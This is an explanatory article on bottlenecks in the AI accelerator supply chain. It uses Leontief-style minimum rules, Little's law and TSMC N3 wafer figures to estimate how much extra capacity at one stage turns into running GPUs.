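# Bottleneck arithmetic in the AI chip supply chain: how much extra capacity becomes running GPUs

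## From silicon wafer to running accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for the calculations inside AI models, with memory beside the processor. Nvidia sells most of them, under the older name graphics processing unit (GPU). Google designs the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon designs Trainium. Companies that train and run large AI models install hundreds of thousands of these packages, and for several years they have wanted more than the industry could make or plug in.

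The bottleneck in scaling AI compute has changed over time. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists chip packaging, electricity and data centers as earlier limits in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He expects chip manufacturing to be the main limit up to 2030.

A working accelerator needs a computing chip, memory, a package, a rack and a building, which come from different companies that expand at different speeds. If one of those companies builds a new plant and raises its output by a tenth, the number of accelerators in use may rise by much less, because every accelerator also needs what the other companies supply.

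### The path of one GPU

Nvidia began ramping up production of its newest GPU, Rubin, in 2026. Its predecessor, Blackwell, takes much the same route through the factories, which Nvidia showed in a short film during a keynote, *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* (2025).

It starts at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, with a blank disc of silicon twelve inches across. The work happens in a cleanroom, the dust-controlled factory space in which chipmaking machines must stand. Over hundreds of steps the machines lay down thin films, print patterns on them with light and etch material away, until the disc carries dozens of copies of the same processor. For the finest layers TSMC needs an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, or EUV tool, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those. A disc that carries the computing parts of accelerators or other processors is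 a logic wafer. Most of Rubin's logic wafers come from N3, TSMC's 3-nanometer family of manufacturing processes. (The number is the name of a generation. Nothing on the chip measures three nanometers.)

Each wafer is then tested and cut into individual dies, some of which do not work. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates how many AI chips the world makes, puts the share that passes at 50 to 85 percent for advanced processes, with larger dies failing more often. Rubin's dies are large. Each GPU has two, with 336 billion transistors in total, according to Nvidia's technical description of the system.

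Other factories make the memory while TSMC makes the logic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and sits right beside the computing die so that data can move between them quickly. A Rubin GPU carries up to 288 gigabytes of it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply essentially the whole HBM market, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in the industry's supply chain.

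Advanced packaging joins logic dies and memory. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, for chip on wafer on substrate, and Akimitsu finds that one firm does close to nine tenths of the advanced packaging that accelerators need. The step uses another silicon wafer, the interposer, which carries only fine metal wiring. In Nvidia's film, one interposer wafer receives 32 Blackwell dies and 128 HBM stacks. Each Blackwell GPU has two dies, so the wafer holds sixteen GPUs with eight stacks of memory each. The assembly is then baked, molded and cured. If a package fails at this point, the manufacturer has to throw away the good dies and memory inside it.

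A Taiwanese testing company, KYEC, runs the finished packages for several hours in ovens at 125 degrees Celsius. Those that pass go to electronics makers such as Foxconn, where robots mount them on circuit boards along with more than 10,000 other components. For Rubin, each board holds two GPUs and one Vera processor (Nvidia's general-purpose CPU), and two boards make a tray. A rack has 18 trays, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in total. Nvidia says a Rubin tray takes about five minutes to assemble, compared with more than an hour and a half for a Blackwell tray. A Blackwell rack contains 1.2 million components and two miles of copper cable, and weighs 1,800 kilograms.

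The rack goes by truck or plane to a data center, where technicians connect it to power, liquid cooling and the network before its GPUs can do any work for customers. In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in a keynote that the first Rubin rack was running at Microsoft (Nvidia 2026, transcript). By June, Nvidia said it was ramping into full production, with rack components coming from 25 factory sites in Taiwan.

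TSMC must make a die before anyone can package it, and the GPU must be packaged before anyone can install it in a rack, so the times for these steps add together. Other work happens in parallel, including the logic dies, memory, interposers, CPUs, network chips, cables, cooling plates, and the building with its power supply. For these, the date depends on whichever part is ready last. A GPU die finished in March can't be used until June if its memory arrives in June.

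Stockpiles ease this a little. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, including $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI assumes that HBM bought ahead of need made up much of the GPU share of those raw materials. A memory stockpile can keep production going through a few months of short supply, but it cannot support a higher rate of production for long.

### The input list for one gigawatt

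The industry often measures AI capacity by power draw. One gigawatt of IT capacity means enough accelerators and supporting servers to draw one gigawatt, not counting cooling and conversion losses. This unit is convenient because it applies to any mix of chips, but it doesn't reflect improvements in the chips. A gigawatt of Rubin does far more work than a gigawatt of the older H100. Analysts who want to measure the work done use the H100-equivalent, which is the computing performance of one H100.

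In the March interview Patel gave a rough list of the wafers that go into one gigawatt of Rubin systems:

| Input | Wafers per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| N3 logic | about 55,000 |
| 5-nanometer logic | about 6,000 |
| DRAM | about 170,000 |

The list covers whole systems. Patel expected most of the CPUs, switches and network chips in the Rubin family to use 3-nanometer wafers as well, so the 55,000 wafers are probably not all for GPUs. The DRAM figure also looks broader than HBM alone, since each Vera CPU has up to 1.5 terabytes of its own memory. These are one analyst's round numbers for one product, and any of them could easily be off by ten percent. The ratios are still informative, with nearly three wafers of DRAM needed for every logic wafer.

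Going from wafers to GPUs takes one more formula, which Epoch AI uses for its estimates:

logic wafers = GPUs ÷ (GPUs' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

As an example with invented but plausible numbers, suppose a wafer has room for 60 dies, enough for 30 two-die GPUs. If 70 percent of the dies work and 95 percent of packages survive, the wafer produces about 20 GPUs. If the die yield rises to 77 percent, the same wafer produces about 22. The wafer list therefore holds only for current yields, and it shrinks as TSMC gets better at making a given chip.

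Within one design, however, the proportions of these inputs are nearly fixed. The interposer is wired for a set number of computing dies and memory stacks in set positions, and the board and rack are designed to fit that package. If Nvidia received 10% more N3 wafers per gigawatt, or 5,500 wafers, it would need 600 more 5-nanometer wafers, 17,000 more DRAM wafers and 10% more packaging to use them all in Rubin systems. Its customers would also need another 100 megawatts of powered floor space. If any of these fell short, some of the extra dies would sit in storage, because the scarcest input limits output.

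The proportions of inputs change from one chip design to the next. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, while the B300, a late Blackwell model, has 288. If we ignore the change in memory generation, a factory that made enough memory for a million H100s could supply fewer than 300,000 B300s. Designers therefore have some control over how much of each input a chip needs, but they make those choices years before the chips ship.

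Buyers can outbid one another for wafers, but total supply won't grow until someone builds and equips the factory space to make more. Epoch AI estimates the price of a 3-nanometer wafer at about $20,000, so the N3 wafers for a gigawatt cost around $1.1 billion. That is about two percent of the roughly $50 billion that Patel estimates for the complete gigawatt, so paying double for the wafers would raise the total by only about two percent. Akimitsu makes the general point that such an input is dangerous far more because it may be unavailable than because it may become expensive.

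### Production time and construction time

The time a single chip spends in production and the time it takes to add capacity both matter here. The second is usually called lead time, the time from ordering or starting something to having it ready for use. The production times below are from Epoch AI, and the construction times are from Patel.

| Stage | In production | To add capacity |
|---|---|---|
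| Logic dies | made about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships | two to three years to build a fab |
| HBM | in hand at least 8 weeks before shipment | two to three years if it takes a new fab |
| Advanced packaging | about 8 weeks before shipment | shorter than for a fab |
| Data center | receives the racks after shipment | less than a year; Amazon's fastest took eight months |

The methodology of Epoch AI's chip components dataset uses 10 weeks instead of 16, counting from the moment TSMC completes the wafer and excluding the weeks of fabrication before that. The two figures probably refer to different points in the fab's work. The shorter one fits the later steps well, which take one to four weeks for testing and cutting the wafer, then about eight for packaging, final assembly and final testing. Epoch AI treats all of these as ranges, with 8 to 14 weeks for logic and 8 to 16 for HBM.

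TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and one to two more to ramp up, with "no shortcuts", according to SemiWiki. Ramping up means bringing the fab's machines to full output. Focus Taiwan, reporting the same remarks, says the additional one to two years are needed to begin mass production, which would push full output later. On SemiWiki's version, a fab begun in January 2027 would reach full output between early 2030 and early 2032, while a data center begun on the same day would be built before the end of 2027.

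TSMC sometimes announces a faster schedule than this. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the company's October 2026 earnings call, reports that TSMC announced another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. Site preparation may well have begun before the announcement, however, and the fab will not be at full output when it produces its first wafers. Much work also remains after construction ends. On the same call, TSMC said that its second Arizona fab was built and that it was installing machines there, but production was not due until the third quarter of 2027.

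The data center figure somewhat understates how long that stage takes, because it covers only construction, and buyers order some of the equipment long before that. Patel says a good part of Google's capital spending in 2026 went to deposits for turbines to be delivered in 2028 and 2029.

During a shortage, an extra order can become extra accelerators within months if a fab has unused capacity. Otherwise the extra supply is years away, which gives the other stages time to expand. An estimate of what more capacity would deliver therefore has to specify a date.

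### How many more GPUs run?

Shipped accelerators are not necessarily running yet, and some finished chips never reach a customer. When the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down inventory that Epoch AI equates to 600,000 to 700,000 units. Those chips had already used up logic wafers, memory and packaging. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI believes most of them were waiting for permission to go to China. An estimate of new computing capacity based on wafer counts would have included all of these chips.

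A gain in capacity can be compared with annual additions or with the installed stock, which is all the accelerators in place and powered at a given date. Suppose the installed stock is 40 gigawatts and the industry adds 20 in a year, bringing it to 60. If the industry adds 22 instead, annual additions are 10 percent higher, but the stock at the end of the year is only 3.3 percent higher. A headline that gives either percentage without its baseline can therefore mislead readers by a factor of three.

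If capacity at one stage of the chain grows by a given percentage, how many more GPUs run, and by when? We can measure the gain with the pass-through, which is the percentage increase in running accelerators divided by the percentage increase in capacity at that stage. If 10 percent more N3 wafers led to 4 percent more running accelerators, the pass-through would be 0.4.

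## Why output follows the scarcest input

Economists have a standard formula for products whose inputs come in fixed proportions. Wassily Leontief, the economist who mapped how American industries supply one another, used it in his 1941 book *The Structure of the American Economy*. For each stage of a supply chain, divide the stage's capacity by the amount that one finished product needs from it. The smallest result is the output of the whole chain:

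output = min(K₁/a₁, K₂/a₂, …, Kₙ/aₙ)

K is a stage's capacity per year, and a is the amount one accelerator needs from that stage, including scrap. "Min" means the smallest number in the list.

Dividing each input's supply by the amount needed per gigawatt puts every stage in the same unit. Suppose chipmakers could supply 605,000 N3 wafers and 1.7 million DRAM wafers a year for Rubin systems. At Patel's rough figures of 55,000 N3 wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt, that is enough logic for 11 gigawatts but enough memory for only 10. Memory is the scarcer input, even though there are nearly three times as many DRAM wafers as N3 wafers.

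In this formula, a surplus of logic can't make up for a shortage of memory. Mustafin and Kantarbayeva (2021) argue in *Resource competition and technological diversity* that this is the right assumption for any single manufacturing method. If a company finds a way to use less of an input, it has a new technology with its own list of requirements. The B300, which carries far more memory than the H100, is a new technology in this sense.

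The assumption also suits short periods. *Global supply chains amplify economic costs of future extreme heat risk* uses the formula for heat waves because companies can't easily replace a missing input that quickly. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* refines the formula by applying the strict rule only to essential inputs. A tire factory stops without rubber but can keep running for a while without its consultants. Chip designers and buyers have some ways to work around a shortage of an essential part, but most of these take time.

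### A chain with four stages

This example uses invented numbers for a chain with four stages, each measured by the number of accelerators it could support in a year.

| Stage | Capacity | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 110 | 10 |
| Memory | 100 | 0 |
| Packaging | 125 | 25 |
| Powered sites | 105 | 5 |

This chain produces 100 running accelerators a year. Memory is the binding stage, the one whose capacity currently limits the whole chain's output. Another stage's slack is how much more output it could support beyond that limit.

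If the memory makers expand by 30%, they can supply enough memory for 130 accelerators, but there are powered sites for only 105. Output rises by 5%, so the average pass-through is 5 ÷ 30, or about 0.17. The pass-through is 1 for the first 5% of extra memory and zero for the rest. If logic or packaging expanded by 30% with no more memory, output would stay at 100.

For a larger gain, several stages have to expand together, each by a different amount:

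| Gain in output | Memory | Powered sites | Logic | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | none | none | none |
| 10% | 10% | 4.8% | none | none |
| 20% | 20% | 14.3% | 9.1% | none |
| 30% | 30% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 4.0% |

In the 20% row, output rises from 100 to 120. This requires powered sites to grow 14.3%, from 105 to 120, and logic to grow 9.1%, from 110 to 120. Packaging can already handle 125. If the logic expansion comes a year late, output is limited to 110 for that year, however much memory and power are ready.

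Slack also protects the chain when capacity falls. A fire that destroyed 10% of memory capacity would cut output by 10%, but packagers would have to lose more than a fifth of their capacity before output fell. Slack does not help if a stage stops completely. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that losing one input can halt production far downstream even when every other component is available.

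During a memory shortage, better packaging yield raises accelerator output, even though more packaging capacity does not. If packagers spoil 5% of the packages, they also lose 5% of the scarce memory. Cutting the loss to 3% would leave 97 good packages in 100 instead of 95, which is 2.1% more accelerators from the same memory.

In the real chain, slack capacity is often busy making something else. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the growth of AI video, reports that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. If the four had taken over all the remaining packaging and memory, they could have made about 11% more accelerators. There was enough logic to make eight times as many accelerators as they did, provided the makers of phone and computer processors gave up theirs. These shares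 show how much supply could have been reallocated, but not whether packaging or memory was scarcer. The study also forecasts that AI's share of advanced logic will rise considerably as the industry moves to 3-nanometer processes.

Output depends on the stage with the smallest capacity, which may not be the stage growing most slowly. A calculator on a Stanford course page, described there as a teaching toy, takes the smallest of several growth rates instead. By default, chip production grows 45% a year, network capacity 35%, memory bandwidth 28% and energy 15%, so the supply of computing grows 15%. This shortcut works only if no stage has slack at the start. Suppose memory can support 100 accelerators and grows 28% a year, while power can support 150 and grows 15%. Output then grows 28% a year for three years, and power becomes the limit only in the fourth.

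### Finding the binding stage

Factory managers call this rule the theory of constraints. Eliyahu Goldratt popularized it in *The Goal* (Goldratt and Cox, 1984), a novel about a failing plant. In the novel, a consultant tells the plant's managers that its capacity rises only when the capacity of its bottlenecks rises. The managers try to find the bottlenecks by calculation, but their records are too unreliable. So they look for the biggest pile of half-finished work and ask which parts the assembly department is always waiting for, and both clues lead them to the same machine.

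In the accelerator chain, a memory shortage should likewise cause finished logic dies to pile up in front of the packaging plants. But the pile may never appear, because Nvidia can see the shortage coming and order fewer dies, and TSMC can sell the wafers to another customer. An observer who saw the low orders for logic might then conclude that demand was weak.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Goal*, a set of course slides on the novel, shows what extra capacity at a bottleneck is worth. Three departments in a row can handle 100, 75 and 110 units a week, and each unit sold earns $100. A $100,000 investment would let the middle department handle 25 more units a week and save $20,000 a year in labor. Its manager counts only the labor savings and calculates a five-year payback. But the extra units are worth $130,000 a year to the company, so the investment pays back in eight or nine months. Adding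 capacity for more than 25 extra units wouldn't raise output further, because the first department can't supply more than 100.

In the accelerator chain, the departments are separate companies. A memory maker that expands is paid for the extra memory, but much of the profit on the extra GPUs goes to Nvidia and its customers. Its payback calculation may therefore look more like the department manager's than the whole company's.

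The slides also list ways to get more from a bottleneck before buying another machine. Managers can keep it running through breaks, send some of its work elsewhere, and inspect parts before they reach it so that it doesn't waste time on bad ones. If they succeed, another stage becomes the bottleneck, and they repeat the process there.

Moving spare workers or machines to the bottleneck doesn't reliably raise output. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) describes the experience of Mark Harris, a doctor who designs staff schedules for hospital emergency departments. When a department has too few nurses, adding doctors doesn't help, because patients wait for nurses while the extra doctors sit idle. Some of the doctors then help with the nursing, which Harris found can cause confusion and make matters worse.

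### When nobody knows which stage will bind

The four-stage example used a known capacity for each stage. Someone planning for 2028 has only a range for each, and that uncertainty lowers the output they should expect.

Suppose two stages, A and B, each turn out to have a capacity of 80 or 120 with equal probability, and the result at one has no influence on the other. Each averages 100. There are four equally likely outcomes:

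| Stage A | Stage B | Output | Output with one more unit at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 80 | 120 | 80 | 81 |
| 120 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| **Average: 100** | **100** | **90** | **90.25** |

Average output is 90, because a good result at one stage can't make up for a bad one at the other. A planner who averages each stage first and then takes the minimum would predict 100. Average output falls further with more stages of this kind, to 85 with three and 82.5 with four, because a single bad result holds output at 80.

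The gap depends on the stages varying independently. If both suppliers base their expansion on the same Nvidia forecast, they may both end up at 80 or both at 120. If they always move together, average output is 100 again.

The last column gives the value of a small addition. One more unit at stage A raises output only when A has 80 and B has 120. That happens a quarter of the time, so the expected gain is a quarter of a unit. With any number of stages, a small addition raises output by its full amount if its stage alone is the scarcest, and otherwise not at all. The expected gain is therefore the size of the addition multiplied by the probability that its stage alone is the scarcest.

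For a small percentage increase in a stage's capacity, the expected pass-through is roughly the probability that the stage will bind. If forecasters thought memory had a 60% chance of being the binding stage in 2028, they should expect 1% more memory to add about 0.6% to output. In the table, A and B tie half the time, and in those cases output rises only if both expand. Exact ties are rare when capacities can take any value, so the probabilities for all the stages add up to one.

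A larger addition runs into the limits of the other stages, as in the four-stage example. Here, the first 40 units added to stage A raise average output by 10 finished units, to 100, and any further units add nothing.

Buying 40 extra units of one input to get 10 more finished units may still be worthwhile if that input is cheap. In *Multi-Resource Investment Strategies*, Harrison and Van Mieghem (1999) found that when a company has to invest in several kinds of capacity before it knows demand, the most profitable plan usually leaves them somewhat unbalanced. An unbalanced plan is never the best one when demand is known. Uncertain supply gives a similar reason to keep a surplus of cheap inputs. The N3 wafers for a gigawatt of Rubin cost about two percent of the complete system. If stage A were that cheap, 40 spare units of it would cost as much as 0.8 of a finished unit and would yield 10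 more finished units on average.

Stockpiles can recover part of the lost output, depending on how long a shortfall lasts. Suppose stage A supplies 80 parts in the first quarter and 120 in the second, while stage B supplies 120 and then 80. Without storage, the chain produces 80 each quarter, or 160 in total. If B's 40 surplus parts are stored, the chain produces 80 and then 120, or 200 in total. But if A stays at 80 for two years, B's surplus parts pile up unused.

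### Faster production and more production

Rubin trays are much quicker to assemble than Blackwell trays, so an assembly line can make many more of them. That yields more running GPUs only if assembly was the bottleneck. Similarly, speeding up a step inside a chip factory can shorten the time each wafer takes without increasing the number of wafers the factory finishes.

The relation between the two is Little's law, which Little proved in 1961. The average number of items in a system equals the average rate at which they arrive, multiplied by the average time each one spends inside. Operations managers usually write it like this:

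output per day = work in progress ÷ cycle time

Work in progress is the number of unfinished items in the factory, and cycle time is how long each takes from start to finish. Average work in progress equals the arrival rate times the average cycle time. To prove this for a factory that starts and ends the period empty, suppose N wafers pass through in T days and together spend A wafer-days inside. The arrival rate is N/T and the average cycle time is A/N. Their product is A/T, which is the average work in progress.

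*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008), a textbook chapter, applies the law to a chip factory that starts 1,000 wafers a day and has 45,000 in progress on average, so a wafer takes an average of 45 days. If engineers cut that time to 36 days and the factory still starts 1,000 wafers a day, work in progress falls to 36,000 wafers but output remains 1,000 a day.

If the engineers removed nine days of waiting after the wafers had passed the busiest machines, 9,000 wafers would reach customers earlier than planned, a one-time gain of about 2.5% of a year's production. A shorter cycle also brings the first chips of a new design to market sooner and ties up less money in unfinished wafers.

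Whether a shorter cycle can do more than this depends on how full the machines are. Project Production Institute's *Little's Law* (2016) explains critical work in progress, a benchmark from the textbook writers Hopp and Spearman that multiplies the output rate of the slowest step by the time an item would take if it never waited. If the slowest group of machines can process 1,000 wafers a day and a wafer needs 30 days without waiting, the critical level is 30,000 wafers. With only 24,000 in the factory, output would be 800 a day, and a shorter cycle would raise it. With 45,000, the slowest machines are already full and every wafer spends 15 days waiting. Real factories need more than the critical level, because breakdowns and uneven deliveries would otherwise sometimes leave the slowest machines without work.

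Starting more wafers on a line already at capacity increases work in progress and cycle time with no benefit, as Rust notes in *Using Little's Law to Estimate Cycle Time and Cost* (2008), written at the chipmaker AMD. To raise output, engineers have to reduce the time each wafer needs on the busiest machines. If that time falls by 10%, those machines can process 11% more wafers.

In Goldratt and Cox, the plant has made the opposite mistake. It replaced ten old machines of three types with one new machine, which cut the time to make a part from 14 minutes to ten. Two of the old machines did the first step, taking two minutes a part; five did the second, taking eight; and three did the third, taking four. If they worked on nothing else, they could complete 37.5 parts an hour, with the second step as the limit. The new machine is the plant's cheapest way to make the parts, but it completes only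 six an hour and is now a bottleneck.

Little's law holds for averages in a reasonably stable system, and chip factories often aren't very stable. Rust mentions shifting bottlenecks, changes in product mix, and unexpected machine outages. For the law to hold in a factory that never empties, Little and Graves say that work in progress should be about the same at the start and end of the period, and that its average age should be neither rising nor falling. A new fab that is still filling with wafers doesn't meet the first condition.

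Unsold goods can violate the second condition. Little and Graves imagine a shop that always has 100 dolls and sells two a week, so dividing stock by sales gives an average wait of 50 weeks. But customers dislike dolls with mauve hats, so these slowly accumulate on the shelves while the others sell in less than 50 weeks. Similarly, because Nvidia's inventory includes H200 chips awaiting permission to go to China, dividing its total inventory by its shipments could overestimate how long an ordinary GPU waits for a customer.

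These rules concern the time to make a chip. The time to build a factory depends on critical paths and Amdahl's law, which is related to the minimum rule.

### Shipments and the installed stock

The minimum rule gives output per year, but AI companies train and run their models on the whole installed stock of GPUs. The percentage gain in that stock equals the percentage gain in shipments times the share of the year-end stock that shipped during the year. If that share is 60%, 10% more shipments add 6% to the stock, assuming customers install everything they receive.

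The new chips' share depends on the unit of measurement. In the earlier example, where the industry grew from 40 gigawatts to 60 in a year, new chips make up a third of the year-end power draw. But if a gigawatt of new chips does three times as much work as a gigawatt of old ones, they provide 60% of total computing performance. Ten percent more shipments would then add 6% to the stock in H100-equivalents, compared with 3.3% in gigawatts. Both figures are correct, so a forecaster has to state the unit.

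It also matters how long the higher shipments last. Suppose new chips are 60% of the stock at the end of every year. If nobody retires old chips, the stock must be growing 2.5-fold a year, and 10% more shipments have these effects:

| | Stock gain if shipments are higher every year | Stock gain if they are higher in year 1 only |
|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| End of year 2 | 8.4% | 2.4% |
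| End of year 3 | 9.4% | 1.0% |

A permanent 10% increase in capacity gradually raises the stock of installed chips by nearly 10%. The effect of a single good year fades quickly because the industry soon installs many more chips.

In the four-stage chain, 30% more memory raises output by 5%. If the first year's output makes up 60% of the stock at the end of that year, the stock is 3% larger, so the pass-through from memory to the stock is 0.1. If the extra memory reaches the packaging plants in time for only the second half of the year's shipments, the stock is about 1.5% larger.

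## Logic wafers

In 2025, the four largest AI chip designers used only about 11% of the world's advanced logic output, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The fabs were already busy, but the designers could outbid the makers of phone, PC and network chips for a larger share without waiting for TSMC to add capacity. In 2026, the newest accelerators moved to TSMC's N3 process, and AI began to take more than half of N3 wafers.

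### How N3 filled up

N3 wafers first brought in revenue in 2023, and most of the early ones went into phones and PCs. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, lists the main customers as Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel.

Then the accelerator designers moved to N3 almost together. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a process from the 5-nanometer family, while Rubin uses N3. Google's seventh- and eighth-generation TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X also use N3. So do many of the chips around the accelerator, including the Vera CPU, the switches that connect GPUs, and the signal processors in optical links. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei also mentioned the base dies at the bottom of HBM stacks, so some of the memory needs N3 wafers.

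In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output that year and 86% in 2027. As that share rises, AI companies have less left to take from anyone else:

| Output measured | AI share | Extra AI wafers if AI took all the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic, 2025 | about 11% | about 810% |
| N3, 2026 | just under 60% | about 70% |
| N3, 2027 | 86% | 16% |

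The first row isn't directly comparable with the other two. Epoch AI counts only accelerators from four designers and divides by a larger total that includes 5-nanometer wafers. It calculates everyone else's share as a remainder, which may include some unused capacity. The SemiAnalysis figures include CPUs and network chips and cover only N3. Part of the jump from 11% to 60% therefore comes from the change in definition.

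TSMC was slow to expand because it didn't invest enough early on. Chiam and colleagues note that the boom in AI data centers began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. Because new fabs take so long to build and ramp up, most of the wafers from that spending will arrive after 2027. TSMC also normally added no capacity to a process once it had reached its planned size. It kept its land in Taiwan for the newest process, now the 2-nanometer family, N2. In April 2026 Wei announced an exception for N3.

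### Moving wafers from phones to AI

TSMC can supply an AI company with more N3 wafers by reallocating wafers that another customer would have used or by making more in total. Reallocation can begin within months because the machines are already running. Increasing total output mostly has to wait for new factory space.

New capacity and wafers given up by other customers both contribute to the growth that SemiAnalysis forecasts. Suppose TSMC makes 100 N3 wafers in 2026 and 125 in 2027 (the 25% growth is an invented figure). AI's share rises from 60% to 86%, so AI gets 60 wafers in the first year and 107.5 in the second. Of the 47.5 extra wafers, 25 come from new capacity and 22.5 come from other customers. In 2028 the other customers would have only 17.5 left to give up.

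Phones are the largest remaining source. SemiAnalysis put their N3 wafers for 2026 at 437,000 and worked out what some of those could make instead:

| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Rubin GPUs | Or seventh-generation TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

These GPUs would also need memory and packaging, as Chiam and colleagues point out.

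The press reports of capacity given below suggest that TSMC will make roughly 1.9 million N3 wafers in 2026. AI's share would be about 1.1 million. Moving 5% of the phone wafers to AI would raise AI's supply by about 2%, and moving 25% would raise it by about 10%. The increase in GPUs shipped in 2026 would be smaller, since a wafer that TSMC starts in October doesn't become a shipped GPU until the following year.

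The larger case depends on phone makers giving up their orders. In early 2026 they had ordered enough for phone sales to grow by a few percent, but memory prices were pushing up the cost of phones, and SemiAnalysis saw signs that sales would fall by a little over 10%. Wei also said in April that the phone and PC markets had softened, but that high-end phones were doing better. Those phones are the most likely to use N3, so a fall in total phone sales may free proportionally fewer N3 wafers.

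TSMC's revenue from phone chips fell 11% in the first quarter of 2026 and 4% in the second, then rose 10% in the third. The rise doesn't show whether phone makers released N3 wafers, because TSMC was also increasing its output of N2, which phone makers have begun to use. Some of the expected shift in 2027 comes from phone designs that were going to move to N2 anyway, so their makers lose nothing by leaving N3 as long as TSMC can supply enough N2 wafers. According to 张, TSMC expects annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027.

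"Outbidding" only loosely describes how TSMC divides its wafers. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said he would like to charge four or five times as much but that customers couldn't survive it. SemiAnalysis thinks AI customers get priority because their chips bring in more revenue and because they can point to several years of commitments from the large AI labs. TSMC denies that it favors some customers over others, but its sales have shifted toward AI. High-performance computing, the category that includes accelerators, grew from 61% of revenue in the first quarter to 68% in the third, while phones fell from 26% to 21%.

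### How many GPUs a wafer makes

The SemiAnalysis estimate implies about 6.4 Rubin GPUs per wafer (700,000 GPUs divided by 109,250 wafers). The 5% case appears to give 4.6 only because its GPU count, a fifth of 0.7 million or 0.14 million, is rounded to 0.1 million. Far more GPU dies than that fit on a wafer.

A standard lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimeters at once, so a single die can't be larger than 858 square millimeters. A common approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer is:

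dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of a die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimeter wafer and the largest possible die, this gives 82 − 23, or about 60 dies, enough for about 30 Rubin GPUs at two dies each. More would fit if Rubin's dies are smaller than the maximum.

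Defects explain some of the difference. If 50 to 85% of dies work, which is Epoch AI's range, and 95% of packages survive, a wafer makes 14 to 24 finished GPUs. Defects alone would reduce that number to 6.4 only if about 22% of the dies worked.

The other chips in the rack explain some more of the gap. Each pair of GPUs contains four large dies and shares one Vera CPU. If each CPU used as much wafer area as one GPU die, the CPUs would add a quarter to the number of wafers needed, giving 11 to 19 GPUs per wafer. To bring that down to 6.4, the switches and other network chips would have to use about as many N3 wafers as the GPU dies even at the lowest yield, and two and a half times as many at the highest, which seems like too much.

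Patel's figures for a complete system give a similar number. At 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, 109,250 wafers would supply about two gigawatts. Divided among 700,000 GPUs, that is about 2.8 kilowatts each, or 204 kilowatts for a rack of 72, which is plausible. So SemiAnalysis probably counted a share of the whole system's N3 wafers for each GPU, though part of the gap remains unexplained. Both estimates come from the same firm, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the number is right.

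If the CPUs and network chips already had their wafers and all 109,250 extra wafers went into GPU dies, the same calculation would give 1.6 to 2.6 million GPUs instead of 0.7 million. Memory and packaging would then be even more likely to set the limit.

### More wafers from existing fabs

SemiAnalysis expected N3 to run at more than 100% of its capacity in the second half of 2026. This is possible because nominal capacity is a planning figure based on assumptions about how fast the machines work and how often they stop for maintenance. Suppose planners expect the busiest machines to be available 90% of the time and calculate a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month. If engineers keep those machines available 94% of the time, the fab can make about 104,400 wafers a month, or 104% of nominal capacity.

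TSMC was also moving some process layers to other fabs, which it describes as flexible support among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer processes. A chip has many layers, and a fab with older machines can make some of them. Moving layers raises N3 output if it takes work off the busiest machines and the second fab has spare capacity. Moving steps that use other machines may only free floor space.

A third method is to convert 5-nanometer machines to N3, which TSMC is doing in Taiwan. This raises N3 output without a new building, but it takes capacity from 5-nanometer customers, including Nvidia, whose Blackwell GPUs use a 5-nanometer process. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell than Rubin GPUs in 2026, so some of the extra N3 wafers could replace wafers for other AI chips.

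### TSMC's new capacity

Larger increases have to wait for cleanroom space. TSMC first planned three more N3 fabs, and by October 2026 it had added a fourth:

| N3 fab | Volume production due |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan, first new fab | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new fab | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

Wafer-count estimates come from analysts and the press. In August 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper report that N3 would reach 180,000 wafers a month early in the fourth quarter, two to three months ahead of expectations. A later TrendForce article gave 150,000 a month for the first half of the year, so the increase would be 20% within a year, before any of the new fabs opens.

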